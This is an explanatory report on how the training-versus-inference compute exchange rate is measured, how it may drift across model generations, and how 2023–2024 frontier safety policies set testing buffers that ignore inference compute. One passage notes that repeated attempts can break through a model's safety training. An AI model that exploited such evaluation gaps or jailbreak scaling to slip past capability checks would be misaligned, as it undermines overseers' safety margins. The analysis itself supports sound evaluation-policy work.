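# How the exchange rate between training and inference compute changes across AI model generations

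## What the exchange rate measures and how it can drift

An AI model uses computation in training and in inference. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) until the model does well on a large body of examples. During inference, the finished model works on a task. More computation at either stage tends to improve performance, so a model trained with less computation can match one trained with more by working on the problem for longer. The exchange rate between training and inference compute measures how much of one can substitute for a given amount of the other.

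Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that training the model Grok 4 took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Inference compute here means the computation a finished model uses on one task. It can also be measured in FLOP, but people mostly count it in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model reads and writes.

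*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard approximations that link the two units. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, and running it takes about 2N FLOP per token. Training takes three times as much compute per token because it also requires a backward pass through the model to calculate the adjustments. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6×10²⁴ FLOP. One attempt at a task that uses a million tokens takes about 2×10¹⁷ FLOP, or about one thirty-millionth as much.

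Only ratios are much use for comparing amounts this far apart, and they are usually expressed in orders of magnitude (OOM). One OOM is a factor of ten, two OOM are a factor of 100, a doubling is about 0.3 OOM, and 1.4 OOM is a factor of about 25.

### Curves of equal capability

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, plotted early examples of the curves that define the exchange rate. Jones used AlphaZero, a method in which a network plays against itself and searches ahead through possible moves, to train about 200 small neural networks to play the board game Hex. A network can search more positions in a match than it did in training, so Jones could vary training and inference compute separately and find the combinations that just reached each playing strength. The combinations for a given strength form a curve of equal capability on a chart of training compute against inference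 compute.

On logarithmic axes, the middle of such a curve is close to a straight line. Its slope gives the exchange rate, r, which is the number of orders of magnitude of training compute that one order of magnitude of inference compute can replace at equal performance. If r is 1, ten times the inference compute replaces ten times the training compute. If r is 0.5, replacing ten times the training compute takes a hundred times the inference compute. According to Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, estimates on current margins have often fallen between those two values.

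Sources differ on whether they divide training by inference or inference by training. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* describes a trade of β OOM of training for α OOM of inference, so r = β/α. Elsewhere, Epoch AI fixes the training side at 1 OOM and writes c for the inference side, so r = 1/c. The same finding can therefore appear as 1.4 in one source and about 0.7 in another.

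The straight part of each curve eventually ends. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, describes the curves as L-shaped. On each arm of the L, adding more of one kind of compute no longer makes up for a cut in the other. The exchange rate applies around the bend.

The phrase "exchange rate" also has a second use, which is easy to trip over. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, asked how a developer should split one total budget across training and all later use. A model with M times the parameters costs M times as much to train and M times as much to run. For the same total, the smaller model can multiply its inference by

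$$M + 3\,\frac{D_{\text{pretrain}}}{D_{\text{inference}}}\,(M-1)$$

where the two Ds are the tokens in training and the tokens in use. With M = 14, that comes to about 258 times if the model will generate 0.16 tokens in use for each training token, and only about 16 times if it will generate 22. The allowance depends heavily on how busy the model will be. The rate r concerns a single task and does not depend on that at all.

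### Four generations of systems

The way AI systems use extra inference compute has changed a good deal since 2021. Search-based game-playing programs like Jones's used it to build a bigger search tree, ranging from 1 position to 512.

Chat models, which are language models tuned to answer directly, have no built-in search, so researchers added it externally. They either sampled many answers and picked one by vote or with a checker (repeated sampling), or had the model revise its own work. Snell and colleagues had to fine-tune Google's PaLM 2 specifically for revising and checking, because ordinary models of the time were bad at both.

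Reasoning models arrived in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train these models to write a long chain of reasoning before answering. The extra inference compute now goes into generating the model's own output.

A long-running agent is a model of this kind working in a loop with tools. It runs code, reads the result, and tries something else. Its budget can reach tens of millions of tokens per task. *More compute, more capability*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, is about these agents.

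### A simple model of the score

A short formula is enough to say what might change between these generations. Let S be a model's score on some benchmark:

$$S = a + b_T \log_{10}(\text{training}) + b_I \log_{10}(\text{inference})$$

Here b_T is the number of points that ten times the training compute adds, b_I is the number that ten times the inference compute adds, and a covers everything else, such as better data and better algorithms. To keep S fixed while inference goes up by one OOM, training has to go down by b_I/b_T OOM. So

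$$r = \frac{b_I}{b_T}.$$

Decent evidence supports the logarithms. Jones found that playing strength rose by about 500 Elo points (the rating scale used in chess) for each OOM of training compute, between a plateau at random play and another at perfect play. In earlier work on cyberattack tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by the same number of percentage points. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, warns that a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis means the compute required grows exponentially as the score rises, even though the line looks like healthy progress. The line is also only the middle of an S-curve, which is straight from roughly 20% to 80% and then flattens because no score can pass 100%.

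That ceiling is one reason to prefer r to b_I alone. A model near the top of a benchmark gains little from more inference compute, even if it uses that compute well, but it also gains little from more training. If the ceiling reduces both slopes by the same factor, the factor cancels in the ratio. However, most companies do not disclose training compute, so outsiders can rarely calculate the ratio for the newest models, and comparisons across generations often have to rely on b_I.

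Cases where both slopes are available show that the formula is a simplification. OpenAI released two open models on the same date, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and the larger used about nine times as much training compute. Ruiloba Portilla compared their scores at low and high reasoning effort. The difference between the models at one effort setting gives an estimate of b_T, and the difference between effort settings within one model gives b_I. The two models had different values of b_I. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as many points per OOM of tokens as the smaller one, while the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests tool use. It is safest to treat r as a local slope that is reliable near the budgets and on the kind of task where it was measured.

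### Level, slope and range

A capability curve plots a model's score against the inference compute it is allowed. AISI recommends that evaluators report the whole curve, because if the score is still rising when the test stops, the final score is only a lower bound on the model's capability. The useful range, K, is the number of orders of magnitude by which inference compute can grow beyond the tested budget before the score stops rising. The formula for S holds only within this range.

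K depends on the testers as well as on the model. If the testers raise their budget tenfold and the score is still climbing, K falls by 1 even though the model is the same. An apparent plateau in the score may also come from a limit on turns or a timeout, as McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*.

Suppose r = 0.7. A hundredfold increase in inference compute is 2 OOM, which is worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 OOM of training compute, or a factor of about 25. If only the first tenfold increase helps (K = 1), the same hundredfold increase is worth 0.7 OOM, or a factor of about 5.

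The table extends the example to a successor model, using invented numbers. Ten times the training compute adds 10 points in every row, and testers use a budget of 1 million tokens. In the last two rows, the score with that budget stays at 40 to isolate the change.

| Model | Score at 1 million tokens (tested) | At 10 million | At 100 million | Training that 100 times the inference is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
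| Original: r = 0.7, K = 1 | 40 | 47 | 47 | 0.7 OOM, 5 times |
| Higher level | 50 | 57 | 57 | 0.7 OOM, 5 times |
| Steeper slope: r = 1, K = 1 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 1 OOM, 10 times |
| Longer range: r = 0.7, K = 2 | 40 | 47 | 54 | 1.4 OOM, 25 times |

A change in level alone does not affect r. The successor also scores higher at the tested budget, so testing reveals the improvement. A single test at 1 million tokens would miss a change in slope or range, because the original model and both altered ones score 40. If slope and range both change, the effects compound. With r = 1 and K = 2, the extra inference is equivalent to 2 OOM more training compute, a factor of 100. "Drift" means a change in r or K from one model generation to the next. The rate can also drift without any change in how models use inference, because r rises if b_T falls.

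A safety margin is the gap a policy leaves between the level tested and the level that requires stronger safeguards. If the margin is based on one generation's r and K, a rise in either would let extra inference move a later model further across that gap than planned.

The three changes are harder to tell apart in real data than in a table. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example that looks like a change of level. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used roughly 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used roughly 5 million that December. The curve moved left by about 0.9 OOM, which on a logarithmic axis is equivalent to moving up. But we can't tell from one point on each curve whether the slopes are equal.

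Ord's essay takes its example of a pure change in slope from classical game programs. Alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that cannot affect the result, halves the exponent in the compute needed to search ahead, and so doubles the slope on a logarithmic chart. Training for reasoning seems to change level and range instead. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* divides its benefit into a higher score at an equal number of tokens (level) and the ability to use much longer chains of reasoning (range). Ord leaves open whether further reinforcement learning would change the slope.

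Researchers also disagree about what a longer range means. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* sketches curves, using made-up data, that shift left for more capable models and climb for longer before levelling off. Redwood argues that much of that climb comes from bigger tasks taking more work, as they would for a person, and so shouldn't count as inference scaling. The distinction matters for whether AI stays cheaper than human labour, but it matters less for judging a test, since a model that needs 10 million tokens for a long task will fail it at 1 million under either description.

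### Tokens and FLOP

Within a single model, the choice between tokens and FLOP makes almost no difference to the slope. Every token takes about 2N FLOP, so ten times the tokens is ten times the FLOP. The choice matters when a measure compares models of different sizes, as r does, because a smaller model uses fewer FLOP per token.

If a developer picks the size that makes best use of a training budget, the number of parameters grows as roughly the square root of training compute. A model with 1 OOM less training is then about half an OOM cheaper per token. Suppose that r is 0.7 in tokens. The smaller model needs 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 OOM more tokens to catch up with the larger, but only about 0.93 OOM more FLOP, and the rate in FLOP is 1/0.93 ≈ 1.08. In general, under this assumption,

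$$r_{\text{FLOP}} = \frac{r_{\text{token}}}{1 - r_{\text{token}}/2}.$$

A hundredfold increase in inference is worth 25 times the training compute by the token rate and about 140 times by the FLOP rate. Both figures are correct, but the token rate assumes that the larger model uses as many tokens as the smaller one did before the increase, while the FLOP rate assumes that it uses the same amount of inference compute, and therefore fewer tokens. Evaluators usually cap tokens, so the token rate is normally the right one for their results.

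The square-root rule is shaky because developers who expect heavy use train smaller models on more data than it recommends. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated that the leading models of December 2024 were about an order of magnitude smaller than GPT-4. Many models also use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. The two gpt-oss models use 3.6 billion and 5.1 billion, so the larger one needs only 1.4 times as much compute per token, although it took nine times as much compute to train. For that pair, a rate of 0.7 in tokens would be about 0.79 in FLOP, instead of the 1.08 implied by the square-root rule. A rate can therefore stay the same in one unit and change in the other because developers changed how many parameters their models use per token.

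Token counts also differ in what they include. McFadyen and colleagues count everything the model reads and writes, while Ruiloba Portilla counts only output. The first count can be far larger for an agent that rereads a long history at every step. Measuring in dollars adds another source of drift, because token prices differ between models. By the end of 2025, the FrontierMath result took eight to nine times fewer tokens but only about three times less money, because GPT-5.2 cost more per token.

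## Rates measured before reasoning models, 2021 to mid-2024

Researchers measured the exchange rate several times before reasoning models existed, on systems ranging from a program that plays the board game Hex to a chat model that solves maths problems. They rarely called it an exchange rate and used different units, so most of the figures below need some conversion.

### Tree search in a board game

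In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones chose the game partly because its difficulty changes with the size of the board. The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, which gave Jones a fixed point for the Elo scale. About 200 training runs covered boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and networks from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 copies at intervals during training and rated them by playing about 700 million matches.

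These systems were tiny. Jones capped training on the largest board at about 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly half the compute a 100-billion-parameter language model uses on a single million-token attempt.

Every network searched 64 positions per move during training. For the trade-off, Jones took copies trained on the 9×9 board and had them play with search trees of anywhere from 1 to 512 positions. Each copy's strength followed an S-curve as the tree grew. Jones then found the cheapest combinations of training and search for each Elo rating, and ten times the training compute replaced about 15 times the test-time compute. Since 15 is 1.18 OOM,

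$$r = \frac{1}{\log_{10} 15} \approx 0.85.$$

The trade-off stayed linear on logarithmic axes until the search tree was down to one position, with no search left to remove. This rate is measured in compute. A rate measured in positions searched would be somewhat lower, because larger networks use more compute per position.

Jones had expected test-time compute to be much "cheaper" than training compute and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones decided the reason was that a search during a match only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve the network's play across all the positions it might meet. This explains well why a little search can replace a lot of training, but not why the rate is 0.85 rather than, say, 0.3.

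Jones also noticed that a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time. The same win rate appears in a toy game where each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins. Jones acknowledged that this could be a coincidence. But the toy game closely resembles a method researchers were starting to use with language models, in which they drew many answers and kept the best.

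### Early sampling from language models

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) tried this with GPT-3 at OpenAI in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They wrote 8,500 school-level maths problems, the GSM8K dataset, and trained a second model, a verifier, to estimate whether a solution was correct. At test time, a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model wrote 100 solutions to each problem and returned the one the verifier ranked highest. This method did better than a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once.

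The larger model took 26 times as much compute to train, according to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), which expresses such improvements as equivalent amounts of training compute. That is 1.4 OOM of training for 2 OOM of inference, so r was at least 0.7. Counting the verifier's reading of each solution raises the inference increase to about 200 times and lowers the bound to about 0.6.

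Accuracy rose with the number of solutions per problem only up to 400, then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that with so many candidates, the search begins to find wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

DeepMind went much further with AlphaCode, a system for programming competitions. It drew up to a million programs per problem, discarded those that failed the example tests in the problem statement, and submitted ten of the rest. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that the share of problems solved rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of samples, and that it rose faster for larger models. On the validation problems, the 9-billion-parameter and 41-billion-parameter models both solved 16.9% with 1,000 samples. With a million samples, the smaller model reached 30.1%, a gain of 4.4 points per OOM, and the larger reached 31.8%, a gain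 of 5.0 points per OOM.

The method of choosing among samples could affect the slope too. Changes to the fine-tuning of a 1-billion-parameter model nearly doubled its score at 1,000 samples, from 6.7% to 12.4%, but left the slope at around 4 points per OOM. The developers then grouped the surviving programs by how they behaved on extra inputs and submitted one from each of several groups. This made no difference at 1,000 samples, but it added 4 points at a million and raised the slope to 5.4. On the same problems, though, grouping helped the 41-billion-parameter model at every budget without steepening its curve.

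### Villalobos and Atkinson's comparison of techniques

*Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, July 2023), a report for Epoch AI, brought together this kind of evidence for five techniques. Two of them, tree search and repeated sampling, are described above. The other three are overtraining, pruning and chain of thought. Overtraining means training a smaller model on more data than would be best for the training budget alone, so that it takes less compute to run. Pruning removes the less useful connections from a network. With chain of thought, a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

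For each technique, Epoch AI estimated a "span of efficient exchange", the stretch of the equal-capability curve where the marginal rate is better than 6 to 1. On logarithmic axes, this means r is between about 1/6 and 6, which is a generous cutoff. Epoch AI reports the largest spans it found. Each r in the table is the training span divided by the inference span, so it is an average over the whole stretch.

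| Technique | Training span | Inference span | Average r | Effect of scaling up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 1.2 OOM | 0.7 OOM | 1.7 | None |
| Tree search | 1.6 OOM | 1.6 OOM | 1 | Span drops suddenly towards zero near perfect play |
| Pruning | About 1 OOM | About 1 OOM | 1 | Span grows slightly |
| Repeated sampling, answers cheap to check | 3 OOM | 6 OOM | 0.5 | Span grows |
| Repeated sampling, answers expensive to check | 1 OOM | 1.45 OOM | 0.7 | None |
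| Chain of thought | No estimate | No estimate | | Unknown |

From this, Villalobos and Atkinson drew the rule of thumb that each technique can save about one order of magnitude of either training or inference compute in exchange for somewhat more than one order of magnitude of the other.

The rule combines overtraining and pruning, which developers choose while making a model, with search, sampling and chain of thought. Only the last three are available to someone who wants more out of a finished model. For language models, the relevant rows for judging what extra inference could add to a tested model are therefore the two for sampling, with rates of 0.5 and 0.7. The models of 2023 normally answered once, at the low-inference end of both spans, so nearly all of the range was still unused.

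The rule of thumb doesn't apply to tasks where a machine can easily check an answer and wrong attempts do little harm, such as writing a program to pass a set of tests or proving a theorem in a formal language. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that 6 OOM of extra inference could replace 3 OOM of training on these tasks. The rate is worse than for other tasks, but it holds over a much wider range, so the total reduction in training compute is far larger, a factor of 1,000. They didn't expect many economically important tasks to be like this, but they mentioned hacking as a possible one, which makes the exception more important for safety than its rarity might suggest.

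They also considered combining techniques. In at least one case the savings added up fully, but they expected most combinations to interfere with each other and put the practical limit at 2 to 3 OOM. A gap of 2 OOM is about the difference in training compute between GPT-3 and GPT-4. They concluded that a developer could use extra inference to preview, on some tasks, a model larger than any then in existence, but that running a model this way would be too expensive to offer to the public.

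The last column of the table gives an early forecast of how the exchange rate will drift, and the direction depends on the technique. When answers are easy to check, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that both sides of the span, the extra inference and the training compute it replaces, grow by 0.75 OOM for every OOM of training compute. Suppose one model can trade 6 OOM of inference for 3 of training. By their estimate, a successor with 100 times the training compute could trade 7.5 for 4.5. The average rate would rise from 0.5 to 0.6 OOM of training per OOM of inference. Using all the extra inference would be equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 30,000, up from 1,000.

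Tree search shows the opposite trend, because a nearly perfect player has little to gain from searching. With pruning, each OOM of added training saves more inference as models grow, so r falls even as the span lengthens. Villalobos and Atkinson advised scepticism about their pruning figures, which are extrapolated over many orders of magnitude.

### One small model against a model 14 times larger

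The most detailed experiment of the period is by Snell and colleagues in 2024. They gave a small PaLM 2 model 500 problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition questions. The model could use extra inference compute to revise its answers in sequence or to search with a verifier that scored each step of a solution. They sorted the questions into five levels of difficulty by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 tries, then picked the best strategy for each level. This matched plain sampling with as little as a quarter of the compute, using 64 samples instead of 256 in one comparison.

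They then compared the small model with one that had about 14 times the parameters and answered once. For the same total compute, the small model could use about 258, 63 or 16 times its normal inference at the three levels of use that they tried. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, the conference version of the paper, give the small model's relative advantage in accuracy when it revised its answers:

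| Questions | 258 times the inference | 63 times | 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | +21.6% | +16.7% | +5.4% |
| Medium | +27.8% | +3.5% | −24.3% |
| Hard | +11.8% | −11.9% | −37.2% |

Snell and colleagues wanted to know which model was the better use of compute, but the signs in this table also put limits on r. Both models trained on the same amount of data, so the larger one took 14 times the training compute, or 1.15 OOM. On hard questions, the small model was behind with 63 times the inference (1.80 OOM) and ahead with 258 times (2.41 OOM). The two models must have performed equally well somewhere in between, so r was between 0.48 (1.15/2.41) and 0.64 (1.15/1.80). The same reasoning gives 0.64 to 0.96 for medium questions, probably near the bottom of that range because the small model was only just ahead with 63 times the inference. For easy questions, r was above 0.96.

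The rate therefore varied by a factor of about two with question difficulty, even within one model and one benchmark. Extra inference compute barely helped on the hardest questions, so r must have been close to zero there. Snell and colleagues concluded that training and inference compute are not exchangeable one for one.

These figures may be a little high. A developer with 14 times the training compute would normally use some of it on more data, and would probably get a better model than the one in the comparison. The experiment also used known correct answers to judge difficulty, and did not count the 2,048 tries toward the small model's compute. The rates also depend on having a good strategy. With plain sampling, matching the larger model might have taken four times as many samples, which would have lowered a rate of 0.64 to about 0.48.

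### Ten thousand attempts

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of a model's independent attempts is correct. Coverage kept rising as the number of attempts increased by four orders of magnitude. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems in one attempt and 7.1% in 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% in one attempt to 56% in 250. The best system at the time scored 43% with a single attempt.

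The 43% result cannot be used to calculate r because it came from a mixture of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed its model's training compute.

The comparison between Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct is more useful. Meta trained both on about 15 trillion tokens, so the larger model took about nine times the compute to train. It also takes about nine times the compute to produce each token, so the smaller model can make about nine attempts for each one by the larger with the same inference FLOP. Brown and colleagues found that with equal inference FLOP, the smaller model always had higher coverage on three of their four sets of problems. It needed less than nine times as many attempts to make up for having about a ninth of the training compute, so r was above 1 in tokens. On the fourth set, the competitive programming problems in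 CodeContests, the larger model was almost always ahead, so r was generally below 1.

The smaller model took less compute both to train and to reach the same coverage, so there was no tradeoff between training and inference FLOP, even though the rate in tokens was above 1.

Coverage only counts as performance if something can pick out the correct answer. MiniF2F-MATH, one of the three sets where the smaller model won, consists of formal proofs that a computer can check. The other two, GSM8K and MATH, have no such checker. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 100 to 10,000 attempts on MATH, its coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. Brown and colleagues tried selecting the most common answer and using a separate model to score the answers, but the larger of the two gains in accuracy over the same range was only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Correct answers to the harder problems were too rare to be the most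 common. In practice, the selection methods limited the useful range to about 100 attempts, or 2 OOM above a single answer.

Why coverage rises so steadily is a question in itself. For any one problem it shouldn't. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each try, its chance of failing k times in a row is

$$(1-p)^k,$$

which falls away quickly once k is larger than 1/p. A problem with p = 10% takes 7 tries for a better-than-even chance of success, and one with p = 0.1% takes 693. A curve that climbs gradually over four orders of magnitude must therefore come from a mixture of problems with very different values of p, which the model solves at very different points along the way. So the slope depends on which problems are in the benchmark, and a benchmark with a different spread of difficulty would give the same model a different b_I.

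Brown and colleagues fitted the curves with a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), which examines where that law comes from, notes that Hughes and colleagues independently found the same pattern in repeated attempts to break through a model's safety training with text, images or audio.

### Did larger models have steeper curves?

Brown and colleagues also compared the coverage curves of different models within a family, such as the eight Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. With the number of attempts on a logarithmic axis, the curves had similar slopes and differed mainly in horizontal position. Small and large models needed to increase their attempts by about the same factor to go from one level of coverage to another.

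This may not contradict the AlphaCode result. AlphaCode's scores were all below 35%, on the lower half of an S-curve, where the slope is still increasing. If two models follow the same S-curve and the better one is further along it, the better one will have the steeper slope at any given budget. Then b_I and b_T both rise, and r need not change. The AlphaCode data don't rule out a change in the shape of the curve, but they aren't strong evidence for one.

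Models in a family also share most of their training data and methods, so they are a poor guide to what happens when those change. All eight Pythia models scored zero on CodeContests even after 10,000 attempts, while Gemma-2B reached 7.1%. Brown and colleagues suspected that the Pythia models had been trained on too little code.

### The rates together

The table gives the rates that can be calculated from these experiments. The Hex figure and the two from Villalobos and Atkinson are in units of compute, and the others are in tokens or samples.

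| Experiment | Less training by | More inference by | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, Hex | 10 times | About 15 times | 0.85 |
| Cobbe and colleagues, school maths with a verifier | 26 times | 100 times, or less | At least 0.7 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, answers expensive to check | 10 times | 28 times | 0.7 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, answers cheap to check | 1,000 times | 1 million times | 0.5 |
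| Snell and colleagues, easy questions | 14 times | Under 16 times | Above 0.96 |
| Snell and colleagues, medium questions | 14 times | 16 to 63 times | 0.64 to 0.96 |
| Snell and colleagues, hard questions | 14 times | 63 to 258 times | 0.48 to 0.64 |
| Brown and colleagues, formal proofs | 9 times | Under 9 times | Above 1 |
| Brown and colleagues, competitive programming | 9 times | Usually over 9 times | Usually below 1 |

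### What a careful reader would have believed in mid-2024

From this work, a reader could reasonably have expected the exchange rate, r, to lie between 0.5 and 1 on most tasks, with lower values for hard problems and higher values for easy ones. Forethought later took this range from Jones and from Villalobos and Atkinson, and a 2026 re-estimate by Ruiloba Portilla also falls within it.

Epoch AI used a round figure of 1 for r and argued that AI companies should use about as much compute for inference as for training, because the best ratio of inference to training compute in its model equals r. A statement by Sam Altman that OpenAI was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year, allowed a rough check. A typical training run used about 10 trillion tokens and three times as much compute per token, which gives a ratio of 1.2. This is weak evidence, since companies have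 to guess at future demand and the calculation assumes that every token came from the same model.

The useful range was much less certain than the rate. Without a good way to check answers, a reasonable guess was that inference compute could usefully increase by about 2 OOM beyond a single answer, equivalent to 1.4 OOM (25 times) more training compute at a rate of 0.7. With an automatic checker, the range was at least 4 OOM and perhaps 6. Anyone concerned about a dangerous capability would have needed to ask first whether success at the task could be checked automatically, as it usually can when breaking into a computer system. Epoch AI also warned that the known techniques might "run out of steam", or that new ones might extend the tradeoff.

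There was very little evidence on whether the exchange rate was stable across model generations. All the experiments compared models of the same generation, most of them from a single family, and nobody had repeated a measurement on a successor. Brown and colleagues found similar slopes across model sizes, which offered some reassurance. But there were also signs that the figures were specific to the models of the time. Snell and colleagues had to fine-tune their model to revise its answers, and they expected future models to learn the skill in ordinary training. Villalobos and Atkinson left the chain-of-thought row of their table blank because people in 2023 either asked a model to reason step by step or didn't, so they had no way to vary the length of the reasoning.

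## Margins written into safety policies in 2023 and 2024

While researchers were making these early measurements, AI companies were writing numbers into their safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities, names three companies that had published detailed policies before the May 2024 summit in Seoul: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each promised to look for early signs of certain dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and to strengthen its safeguards as a model approached one. A company can't test a model continuously, so each also had to decide how often to test and how far below the dangerous level to set its warning threshold.

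### Effective compute

The companies used effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, to measure progress between tests. If a new training method lets a developer use 10²⁵ FLOP to get a result that used to take 4×10²⁵ FLOP, the new model's effective compute is 4×10²⁵ FLOP.

Definitions of effective compute varied. Anthropic (2023), in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, defined it as roughly the compute it would have taken to train the model without any improvements in pretraining (the long first stage of training) or fine-tuning (shorter training afterwards). Anthropic planned to track this through measures such as the model's error in predicting text. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defined it as a measure of performance that combines model size, amount of data, algorithmic progress and compute, using formulas fitted to earlier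 training runs. OpenAI used the term without defining it.

None of these definitions includes inference. If a finished model works for 100 times as long on each task, its score may rise a lot, but its effective compute stays the same.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's policy of September 2023 sorted models into AI Safety Levels. Anthropic's own models were then at level 2, and the company promised to test for level 3 after every fourfold increase in effective compute and also every three months. It aimed to design the tests to trigger while a model was still a factor of 6 in effective compute below level 3, and it called this gap a safety buffer.

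Anthropic made the 6x buffer larger than the 4x testing interval so that it could keep training while it ran the tests. Suppose a model would need just over 6 times its current effective compute to reach level 3, so it doesn't set off the alarm. At the next test, with 4 times the effective compute, it would still need about 1.5 times as much to reach level 3. Anthropic gave no calculation for either the 6x or the 4x figure. The three-month interval was meant to account for improvements in fine-tuning and tools, which can make a model more capable without a new training run.

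Anthropic also expected that the buffer would usually let it keep a model in use if the model turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown. But by then, growth in training could have used up 0.6 OOM of the 0.78 OOM buffer.

The definition of level 3 also allowed for some later improvement. A model qualified if it could show the dangerous capability after extra work that cost less than 1% as much as its training. That work included the best methods Anthropic knew of, including fine-tuning, prompting, tools and scaffolding (software that organises a model's work on a task).

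The policy accounted for inference only in its tests of whether a model could act autonomously. Anthropic set a budget of roughly $1,000 per attempt, about the cost of eight hours of an expert's work, and said it would raise the budget to allow for known efficiency improvements not yet built in. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, because Anthropic thought someone could easily improve on a 10% success rate. Passing 50% of the tasks would set off the alarm. Anthropic said it chose this threshold to implement the buffer, but did not show that it corresponds to a factor of 6.

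Ten tries amount to one order of magnitude of repeated sampling. A model with a 1% chance of success per try would pass a ten-try test only about 10% of the time, while someone who could make 100 tries and check the results would succeed 63% of the time. For misuse, including biological weapons, Anthropic was still designing the tests and set no inference budget.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published in December, OpenAI promised to test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. It gave no reason for choosing a doubling and set no buffer. Forecasts could work much like a buffer, since safeguards were due when OpenAI either reached a given level of risk or expected to reach it. In one of its example scenarios, staff discover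 a much better prompting technique and now forecast that a model still in training will reach the highest level of cybersecurity risk within six months. A team also had to report on risks every month, though managers could change the schedule.

OpenAI said it would test for the "worst known case", using tailored prompts and versions of the model fine-tuned for each kind of misuse. It did not say how much inference compute the testers should use.

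In May 2024, Google DeepMind said it was aiming to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Its safety buffer was the same size as this interval. It planned to design tests that it was confident a model would pass before coming within a factor of six in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a dangerous level. Passing would set off an alarm. A model that narrowly failed to set it off could therefore reach the dangerous level by the next test. With Anthropic's numbers, the model would still be a factor of 1.5 in effective compute below that level.

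Google DeepMind did not explain why it chose a sixfold increase in effective compute, but it estimated that this would mean a model about 2 to 2.5 times larger. It counted capabilities that a model could gain from "any reasonably foreseeable" fine-tuning and scaffolding. Scaffolding often uses more inference, but the company did not mention inference compute or set a budget for it.

### Estimates of what later improvements are worth

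Some evidence on how much a buffer might need to absorb came out in the same month as OpenAI's framework. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson and colleagues surveyed techniques that improve a model after its initial training. They converted the benefits into one unit, the compute-equivalent gain. To calculate it, take a model trained with compute C and measure its score with the technique. Then estimate C′, the training compute that a model would need to reach the same score without it. The gain is

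$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

Davidson and colleagues found typical gains of 5 to 30 times. Preparing a model to use a technique had a one-time cost of under 10% of the cost of pretraining, and often under 0.1%. Most techniques did not raise the cost of inference, but some raised it by up to about 100 times. The full paper gives 200 times for Cobbe and colleagues' verifier.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Inference compute |
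|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 | About 0.1% | No change |
| Chain of thought | Over 9 | None | Up to 10 times |
| Agent that searches through possible actions and tests its code | Over 10 | None | About 80 times |
| Verifier that picks from 100 solutions | Over 26 | About 0.05% | 200 times |

A gain that comes from extra inference can be converted into an exchange rate. The paper's clearest case is AlphaCode, where a model with 300 million parameters solved more problems with a million samples than a model with 9 billion parameters did with 1,000. The larger model took about 100 times as much compute to train, so r was at least 0.67. By the same calculation, r is at least 0.95 for chain of thought and at least 0.53 for the agent, though the agent also learned from running its code, which extra inference alone would not provide.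 All three are in line with the other rates measured before reasoning models.

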